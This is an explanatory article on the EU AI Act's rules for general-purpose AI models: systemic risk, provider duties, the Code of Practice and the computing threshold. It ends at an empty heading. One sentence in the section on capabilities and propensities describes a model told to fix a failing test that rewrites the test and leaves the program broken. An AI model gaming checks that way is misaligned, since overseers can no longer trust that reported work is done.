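# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI models: the AI Act's definition, the named risks and dual-use capabilities

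## General-purpose AI models and the EU rules on them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that offer such models in the EU must look for these risks and reduce them. This is difficult because most of the skills that would help someone make a weapon or break into a network also make a model useful in a laboratory or a software company.

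### One model in three products

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer has adjusted until they turn an input (such as a question, a photograph or program code) into a useful output. Older models usually did one job, such as spotting fraudulent card payments, while a general-purpose model can do many. Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definition: a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of products. Most such models learn by self-supervision, which means they predict held-back pieces of their training data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The definition includes models trained this way but does not require this method.

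The definition also contains no number. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, gives a rule of thumb that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, adds that a model confined to text or to audio can qualify if the medium is flexible enough, and that a model tuned to excel in a single field can qualify too.

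The legislators also wanted to distinguish the model from the AI system for legal certainty, as explained in *Recital 97*, in the online edition of the Act maintained by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Suppose a company trains a language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. A software firm pays for access to the same model and builds a coding assistant that reads a programmer's files and proposes changes. Another firm uses the model in a tool for hospitals that reads the notes on incoming emergency patients and suggests who should see a doctor first. These are three AI systems built on one model, each with its own interface, instructions and connections to other software.

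Under the Act, the company that trained the model is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The makers of the coding assistant and the hospital tool are downstream providers, because they integrate a model into a system. The hospital is a deployer, because it uses a system under its own authority. Someone who asks the chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer, since the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The value chain is made up of everyone from the model's first developer to the people using the products. Under European Commission guidelines, a firm that adjusts another company's model with extra training becomes the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases. The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, even free of charge, wherever it is based.

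Officials and lawyers distinguish models from systems because the two fall under different rules. The European Commission explained that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model's eventual use. For example, the same model might be built into a hospital tool that ranks emergency patients, a chatbot and a coding assistant. The hospital tool is a high-risk system with heavy duties of its own, and the chatbot's provider has to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Neither requirement will usually apply to the coding assistant, but the model's provider has the same obligations in all three cases. The distinction also matters in practice, because a weakness in the model can appear in all three products and the hospital's supplier cannot retrain the model to remove it.

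What a model might do in any of these places depends on its capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program when a user asks. A propensity is something it tends to do. For example, a model told to fix a failing software test may habitually rewrite the test and leave the program broken. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do. The coding assistant may have permission to run commands on a programmer's computer, whereas the hospital tool can only put text in a box on a screen. Testing the model alone will miss this difference in affordances, which can determine whether a flaw causes harm.

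Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators use it as a rough proxy for capability, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced.

### Why the first draft had no place for models

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft followed product safety law, which regulates a product according to what it is for. It would have banned a few practices, placed strict requirements on systems for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, and required transparency about some others, such as chatbots. The rules for a system therefore depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

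This scheme does not cover models without a fixed use. A developer may name no purpose for its model, or hundreds, and either way an official cannot look the model up in a list of high-risk uses. The duties then fall on whichever firm applies the model to a specific task. In the example, that firm is the maker of the hospital tool, and it does not know what data the model was trained on. Some harms also involve no high-risk product. For example, a person could extract help with a pathogen from an ordinary chatbot, which is neither a medical device nor a recruitment system.

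*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, recounts how the rapid spread of generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) forced EU lawmakers to address general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position that would have extended the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems" once the Commission had worked out how. The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023 and asked for direct statutory duties on "foundation models". In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding and untested norms for such models and said they preferred codes of conduct.

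The compromise that negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, in a new Chapter V, but left much of the detail to codes of practice, which neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July. The negotiators met in private and left no public record of how they arrived at the chapter, which makes it harder to establish what they meant by some of its vaguer terms.

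### Who must do what

Chapter V has two levels of duties. The first level applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and consists of four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* gives in full. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, provided that the provider also publishes the parameters and certain technical information.

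That exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, even if they publish the parameters. The Commission's reason is that once a model is openly available, its provider may find the necessary safeguards harder to apply, and users can more easily remove them. The Commission also acknowledged that open release can bring large benefits, including for safety research, and called balancing these against the risks a difficult question.

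The AI Office, which the Commission set up as part of itself in January 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models. References in the Act to the AI Office count as references to the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems but have no equivalent role for models. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning about a model. Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission may then designate the model as one with systemic risk, and it may also do so on its own initiative. Member states are represented on the European AI Board, whose role is largely advisory.

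### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is meant to spell out what companies should do to meet broad duties such as "assess and mitigate". Thirteen independent experts, most of them computer scientists or AI governance researchers, wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups that the AI Office had set up. Around a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the statutory deadline.

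The drafting process was unusual. Experts wrote the Code, rather than officials or the companies, although firms have drafted their own codes under EU data protection law. The experts did not have to reach a consensus, and nobody voted on the result. Model providers had privileged access, including workshops with the chairs to which other participants were not invited. There is a case for this access, because providers know the technology best and only they can sign the Code, but it also gave them more opportunity to make their case than their critics had.

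The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for describing a model, and signatories promise to send the relevant documentation to downstream providers within 14 days of a request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It is by far the longest and covers all stages of risk management, from drawing up scenarios before release to monitoring a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances afterwards.

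Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory, and a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Twenty-six companies signed the 2025 text, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Signing helps a provider demonstrate compliance, though it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that a company gets by following an official European technical standard. The Commission may also count commitments under the Code in a company's favour when it sets a fine. These benefits give a large developer facing a new regulator a real incentive to sign, which makes the Code less optional in practice.

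### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers begin |
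| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission described the dialogues as its first tool of choice and expected to intensify them, using the formal powers when talking is not enough. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), lawyers at Wilson Sonsini wrote that it was difficult to predict how the AI Office would act, and noted that several European bodies, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, had pressed for strong enforcement.

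A week before those powers began, the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation was meant to simplify the Act, and it postponed some of the best-known parts. It did not change the core of the regime for general-purpose models: the definitions of a general-purpose model and of systemic risk, the classification rules, the duties at both levels, and the dates in the table for when those duties take effect.

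The Omnibus changed how a code of practice gains its standing. The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, a formal decision that would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. It also provided for a simpler assessment of whether a code was adequate, and it was unclear which of the two a provider needed before relying on a code. The Omnibus deleted the formal route. The Commission now assesses a code, taking the utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes its conclusion. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, but the legislators explained in a recital that providers should be able to rely on one that has passed the assessment. The existing Code passed on 1 August 2025, when the Commission and the Board both found it adequate.

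Other amendments give the AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. In the earlier example, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot, while national authorities would normally supervise the coding assistant and the hospital tool. The Act now also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources.

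The postponement affects the hospital most. Requirements for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. Until the requirements apply, the maker of the emergency tool doesn't have to meet any high-risk requirements under the Act, but the provider of the model inside it already has duties that the Commission can enforce.

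## What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The heaviest duties in Chapter V apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, so the definition of that term affects which providers must comply. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

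The hospital tool is high-risk because of its use, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that systemic risk comes from what a model can do and may exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

### Risks "specific to" the most advanced models

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A very unlikely event can therefore be a serious risk if it would do enough damage. Suppose a model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of ten deaths a year, the same as a fault that kills ten people every year. But the legislators wrote "combination" rather than "product", so the Commission does not have to treat the two cases alike and could give more weight to the epidemic. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also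 refers signatories to probability and severity when they are in doubt about how to apply its lists of risks.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model's capabilities are therefore judged against those of other models, not by their effects. The "significant impact" required later in the definition does concern effects. Theodoros Karathanasis criticised this wording in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* because it invites confusion between the source of a risk and the extent of its consequences.

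The words "specific to" are the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read them. On the narrowest reading, a risk counts only if its whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, is absent from less advanced models. Hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can also give some help with a cyberattack. On the widest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the capability behind the risk, even if ordinary models share it. Writing fluent text would be enough, so almost any large-scale harm from a chatbot could count.

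A reading between these looks at the level of risk. Older models may carry the same kind of risk, but for it to count as specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, the combination of probability and severity has to be significantly higher in those models. Suppose an older model, which anyone can download, raises the yearly chance of a certain attack from 1% to 3%. A new model that raises it to 10% adds a risk specific to its capabilities, but one that also raises it to 3% does not, even though 3% may be far more than society wants to accept.

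Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider definition but conclude that the reading based on level fits the law best. This reading matches the definition of risk, which is a matter of degree, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, which counts against the widest reading. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

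This reading has the odd result that it may exclude hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A 2024 study cited by Hacker and colleagues found hallucination rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4, both now old models. If better models make fewer errors, the risk of error is not specific to the best ones. A provider or regulator could argue that people are more likely to believe and act on a mistake by a model that is usually right and writes convincingly, so total harm grows even as the error rate falls. Hacker and colleagues consider this only a narrow basis for including hallucinations, because it depends on the situation and on how the model presents its answer.

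The comparison also changes over time, as the European Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects the required level to rise as models improve. A model can therefore stop being among the most advanced even if its behaviour, users and potential harm stay the same. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem.

### Reach, harm and the Union market

The definition covers weapons and threats to democracy, but it also refers to the market. This reflects the AI Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. A narrow reading would count only economic effects. Hacker and colleagues defend a broader reading, in which the market is a space that law creates and regulates, so fundamental rights are part of it. The definition gives this reading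 some support because it includes negative effects on fundamental rights as a cause of market impact, but it still seems to require a market impact in addition to those effects.

For most large harms, the difference hardly matters. An epidemic closes businesses, and a biased model that many employers use to screen applicants keeps qualified people out of jobs. The difference would matter for a harm such as a gradual loss of privacy, which can affect millions of people without clearly affecting trade.

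Under Article 3(65), market impact can be shown through either harm or reach. Harm does not require many users. A model with a few hundred customers could qualify if it were reasonably foreseeable that one of them would use it to start an epidemic. The Act does not define reach. The CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, has proposed a framework for measuring reach that counts the people who interact directly with a model, for example through chatbots.

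A model's reach alone can satisfy the market condition, but the definition also requires a risk, meaning some probability of harm, that is specific to high-impact capabilities. A model that half of Europe used only to correct spelling would probably pose no systemic risk, despite its reach.

The AI Act's rules for classifying models can conflict with its definition of systemic risk. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and one of the criteria it considers is the number of business users. In principle, the Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model because many firms depend on it. The provider would then have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but under Article 3(65) those risks must be specific to capabilities that the model might not have. The legislators did not resolve this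 conflict. If the Commission designated a model for its reach alone, it would have to explain which risks the provider should look for.

Views also differ on whether good safeguards can keep an advanced model out of the systemic-risk class. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might fall outside the class. The Commission lets a provider argue that its advanced model poses no systemic risk, but not on the basis of safeguards. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to mitigate it. The Commission's position is easier to defend in practice, because users may find ways around safeguards.

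### Spread across the value chain

The final condition concerns how the impact spreads, for example when a model's flaw reappears in the products built on it. The grammar of Article 3(65) leaves some doubt about what has to spread. The words "that can be propagated" could apply only to the negative effects just before them, in which case a risk that qualified through reach would not need to spread. The Code of Practice avoids this reading by requiring that the impact on the market be able to spread, whether it comes from reach or from harm.

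The value-chain condition fits weapons awkwardly, because a virus spreads from person to person, not from a provider to its customers. Access to the dangerous capability can still spread through the value chain, since every chatbot or app built on the model may offer the same help. The Act also sets no minimum scale. Recital 110's examples include a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city or community, so a systemic risk does not have to threaten the whole EU.

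### The characteristics in the Code of Practice

Appendix 1.2 of the Code breaks the definition into three essential and six contributing characteristics. The essential characteristics repeat Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and this impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The contributing characteristics make a risk more likely to be systemic.

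| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or first appears in the most advanced models | A model that can analyse larger programs finds more security flaws for an attacker to use |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | A wrong polling date misleads a few people if a model has few users, and can affect turnout if it has millions |
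| High velocity | Harm can come faster than countermeasures | Attackers break into thousands of servers overnight, before the manufacturer can release a repair |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction | An attack on a power grid also cuts off hospitals and water pumps |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The damage lasts, or takes extraordinary effort to repair | A new virus becomes established in the population |
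| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One person releases a pathogen that infects a continent |

Signatories use both lists when they decide which risks their model poses. They first compile possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then examine the nature and sources of each and decide whether it is systemic. Four specified risks are treated as systemic without this test, and every signatory must assess them.

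The Code contains no rule for how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, and a single risk is unlikely to show all of them strongly. The misleading polling date depends on a large number of users, while the engineered pathogen might need only one. Speed, cascades and permanent damage all make it dangerous to wait for the first accident and then correct the rules, which is how regulators have often dealt with new products.

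### Systemic risk in finance and platform law

Economists and bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. If one bank fails and cannot repay its debts to a second, the second may fail too, and worried customers may then withdraw their money from a third, healthy bank. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, in *Systemic Risk* (2008), defined systemic risk as the probability of such accumulating losses, in which an initial event causes one after another along a chain of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues quote Schwarcz alongside an older definition by Kaufman and Scott, "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system".

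In finance, systemic risk comes from the links between institutions. Carey (2025) adds in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this risk arises inside the financial system, whereas many risks from general-purpose models arise from how a model interacts with the society around it. There is also much more evidence about financial crises, since economists can study the 2008 crisis, while several of the worst harms from AI have never happened.

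The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, uses the term in yet another way, without giving a general definition. It applies special duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, a tenth of the population, as the CJEU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025) explains. These companies must assess four groups of systemic risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health and minors.

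| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Links between financial institutions | Very large platforms and search engines | Capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Typical spread | From one institution to the next | Among the users of a platform | From a model into the products built on it |
| Legal test in the EU | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy | Four listed groups of risks | The conditions of Article 3(65) |

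Amazon relied on the financial meaning when it challenged the Commission's decision to treat its store as a very large platform. It argued that online marketplaces do not depend on one another or form a system, so they cannot create systemic risks as banks can. The General Court (2025), the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. According to Stanescu (2026) in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, the judges held that the DSA deals with risks to society as a whole that may affect a large part of the EU's population, regardless of whether marketplaces depend on one another. Amazon said it would appeal, according to the European Newsroom's *Amazon is subject to stricter EU digital rules, court confirms*.

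Scholars disagree about how far the judgment goes. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, reads it as a rejection of analogies with financial regulation. Stanescu accepts that a risk under the DSA does not need linked institutions, but still sees a similarity between how the EU supervises banks and how it supervises platforms. In both fields, the EU places extra duties on a few actors because of the damage they could do, and requires them to look for problems before harm occurs. The court also gave the legislators wide discretion, saying it would strike down only measures that were "manifestly inappropriate".

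Both points are relevant to the AI Act, although the judgment did not concern it. A company could hardly argue that its model poses no systemic risk just because the model is not part of an interconnected system. Supervision is also similar, since providers of the most advanced models have extra duties that begin before release. The case is less helpful for interpreting the AI Act's phrase "specific to", because the DSA has no such requirement. A platform with enough users stays under the DSA's special rules no matter how old its technology is.

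The two laws can also apply to the same product. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a very large platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model and its operator manages risks under the DSA, authorities should presume that the operator has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover appear in the model. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this presumption can work unless companies assess the risks of the model and the platform together. A search engine can show a model's error to millions of people, and assessing the model and the search engine separately would not reveal the size of that problem.

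### Catastrophic and existential risk

People often use "catastrophic risk" for many of the same dangers. In an early draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues noted that some AI companies use the term in their safety frameworks for harms that go beyond individuals. A catastrophe is defined by its severity, whereas Article 3(65) also requires a particular source and a way of spreading. An explosion at a chemical plant caused by a small, specialised control program could be catastrophic without involving a systemic risk under the Act. A very capable general-purpose model might pose a systemic risk without killing anyone, for example by leading thousands of employers to reject suitable applicants.

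Existential risk is a much narrower concept than systemic risk. Philosophers use the term for threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. An advanced model that could cause such an outcome would easily meet the severity part of the Act's definition, but the Act does not require harm that extreme. According to Hacker and colleagues, there was considerable tension during the drafting of the Code over how much attention to give the most extreme risks compared with discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

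### Four test cases

The cases below test each condition. The table applies the reading of "specific to" that compares levels of risk.

| Case | General-purpose model? | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant market impact? | Can spread across the value chain? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level virology help from a frontier model | Yes | Yes, if older models help much less | Yes, through harm to public health | Yes | Yes |
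| Sexual deepfakes from a small open image model | Uncertain | No | Arguably, through harm to fundamental rights | Yes | No |
| Failure of thousands of services that rely on one ordinary model | Yes | No | Yes, through reach | Yes | No |
| Dangerous use of a specialised protein-design model | Probably not | Uncertain | Plausibly, through harm to public health | Yes | Probably not |

Suppose a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, can tell a user why an attempt to grow a virus failed and what to change, as an experienced virologist would. This advice is valuable to vaccine researchers, but it could also help someone with harmful aims get past a problem that would otherwise have stopped them. Such misuse is unlikely but could cause enormous harm. If older models give much weaker advice, the added risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the foreseeable harm to public health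 meets the definition's market-impact requirement. The Code removes most of the remaining doubt about whether this is a systemic risk, because its specified risk for biological weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

The result could change without any improvement in safety. If free models could give equally good advice, the frontier model would no longer add much, and on a strict reading of the definition the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The danger to the public would have grown, because more people could get the help. Signatories would still have to assess the risk because the Code names it, but a provider that relied only on Article 3(65) could argue for leaving it out.

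The harm in the deepfake case is also not specific to high-impact capabilities, but for a different reason. Someone uses a small image model that anyone can download to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The images violate fundamental rights, and developers can build the model into many apps, but models well behind the frontier can already make such images. The model may not even count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates images from text usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, but a model that can only fill in missing parts of pictures does not.

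A provider of a frontier model would have to consider the same harm, because the Code lists non-consensual intimate images among the examples that signatories must draw on when identifying systemic risks. The law thus focuses on the provider of the most advanced model even when a much simpler one causes the harm. The DSA can apply where such images spread on a very large platform. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced these images at scale on the social network X.

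In the third case, thousands of services use the same ordinary language model, perhaps because it is cheap. After a faulty update, it starts giving wrong answers, and customer service lines, payroll programs and insurance offices all have problems on the same morning. The market impact is obvious and the failure has spread along the value chain, but no advanced capability was involved. The case therefore doesn't meet the Act's definition, although a bank regulator would call it systemic more readily than the other three.

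When firms depend on a frontier model that nobody can easily replace, their dependence may be a result of the model's capability. Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about discrimination, arguing that the most advanced models are likely to have the widest use. This reasoning does not apply to the model here, which is popular because it is cheap and good enough. The Commission might still designate the model because of its impact, but the failure that justified the designation would not clearly be a systemic risk.

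ESM3, a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learns from the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins and can propose new ones. Researchers can use such models to design treatments and vaccines. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological weapons attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

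This matters because an attacker has to complete every step. If each of the seven steps had a 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. Raising the chance to 75% for four of the steps would make the attack about five times as likely to succeed, at roughly 4%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Qureshi and colleagues describe their own ratings as subjective and untested. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

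Even if the danger is real, the definition probably does not cover it, because a systemic risk has to come from a general-purpose model. ESM3 can do many different things with proteins but nothing outside biology, and the Act leaves open whether that is "significant generality". Its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, above the one billion that the recitals suggest as a sign of generality. The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not general-purpose. Their criterion is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and they list models built only to simulate physical systems as examples outside the rules. Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, which fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, better than the small one that anyone can download, but compute alone would not make either version general-purpose.

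Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The legislators evidently considered biological models but allowed only general-purpose ones to be designated. The Commission's guidelines allow for exceptional cases, so it could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, or it could revise the guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act so that a specialised model can qualify directly, which would be the most reliable solution but also the slowest. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest export controls, but these would not stop misuse by people already in the EU.

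### Objections and replies

Some critics think "systemic" is the wrong word. Hacker and colleagues argue that a definition based on the capabilities of individual models goes against decades of research in fields such as finance, where scholars study how the parts of a system interact. According to Tech Policy Press's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, the Act treats systemic risk as a stable concept although experts still dispute it.

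However, the word had a broader meaning well before the AI Act. As Carey recounts, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used it in 2003 for risks to the systems on which society depends, such as health, transport and telecommunications. The judgment against Amazon also shows that EU law can use the word without requiring institutions to be linked. The name is therefore not a legal defect, but it can still mislead people, because a risk manager from banking would expect the definition to centre on the third test case and exclude the first.

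The charge of vagueness is more serious. Carey argues that lawmakers made their uncertainty about AI a lasting part of the law instead of reducing it. What counts as a high-impact capability depends on what the best models can do at the time, and the definition offers little guidance on which harms to prevent. This leaves much of the decision to the Code and the companies that apply it, and Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure. The possible scope is wide. According to Carey, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which took the Act's definition as one of its starting points, identifies thirteen categories of risk and fifty contributing sources.

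Precise rules have dangers too, as one of Carey's examples shows. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned the approach, because removing the large fish left a population less likely to produce large ones. AI is changing faster than fish stocks, so a fixed list of dangerous capabilities could soon be out of date. The reading based on the level of risk also lets regulators test an advanced model by comparing what people can do with it and with an older one. Regulators would still have to decide which older model to use and how large a difference is enough, which neither the Act nor the guidelines specify.

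Another objection is that the definition leaves out risks that come from how people arrange and rely on models. These risks can arise without a frontier model. If many banks use models trained on similar data, the models may all recommend selling at the same time and turn a fall in prices into a crash. Several AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, may each behave sensibly and still produce a bad result together. Carey adds that a model below the computing threshold could pose a systemic risk if someone integrated it into critical infrastructure.

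Other rules cover part of this gap. Some uses in critical infrastructure fall under the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. The Code also lists unreliable performance, the number of users and interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. But only providers of the most advanced models have to consult that list, and a risk from a listed source must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

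Limiting the duties to a few providers spares small firms the cost and lets the AI Office concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons, but they object that the Act combines the definition of systemic risk with the question of which providers have duties. They would define systemic risk by the harm and how it spreads, and state separately which providers have duties. They would also delete the reference to the Union market. The deepfakes and the mass failure could then count as systemic risks even if the law placed no additional duties on the providers of the models involved.

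A broader definition alone would not control the banking risk, because each provider can test its own model but cannot see how the banks' other models are behaving. In 2010, the EU dealt with a similar problem in finance by creating the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole.

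## Which models count: high-impact capabilities and the computing threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which models are subject to the special duties for systemic risk. A model is covered if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The Act calls for "indicators and benchmarks" to evaluate high-impact capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers compare models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left the choice of benchmarks to later legislation, so classification for now relies mainly on a simpler rule, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

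The Act lists its criteria for designation in an annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the amount of compute is unknown, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. Other criteria are the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

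No single criterion is decisive, and the annex does not assign them weights. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and it performs as well as the best models on difficult programming tasks. The presumption does not apply, but the Commission could designate the model based on its results.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must track its actual use in case the total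 rises.

In the notification, the provider must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate. It may also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Safeguards do not count for this purpose, so the most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. The Commission wants to see benchmark results or forecasts, and advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

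The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has an easier case for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26. The provider has a right to be heard before a rejection. The duties apply while the Commission is deciding and, if it accepts the arguments, end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

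If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start only when it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

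According to the Commission's guidelines, a company currently has to notify the Commission only if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model or makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company could build one of the world's best models with less compute than that. Article 51 would still classify it as a model with systemic risk, but on the Commission's reading the company would not have to report it, and the Commission would have to find out about it some other way.

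### How to count training compute

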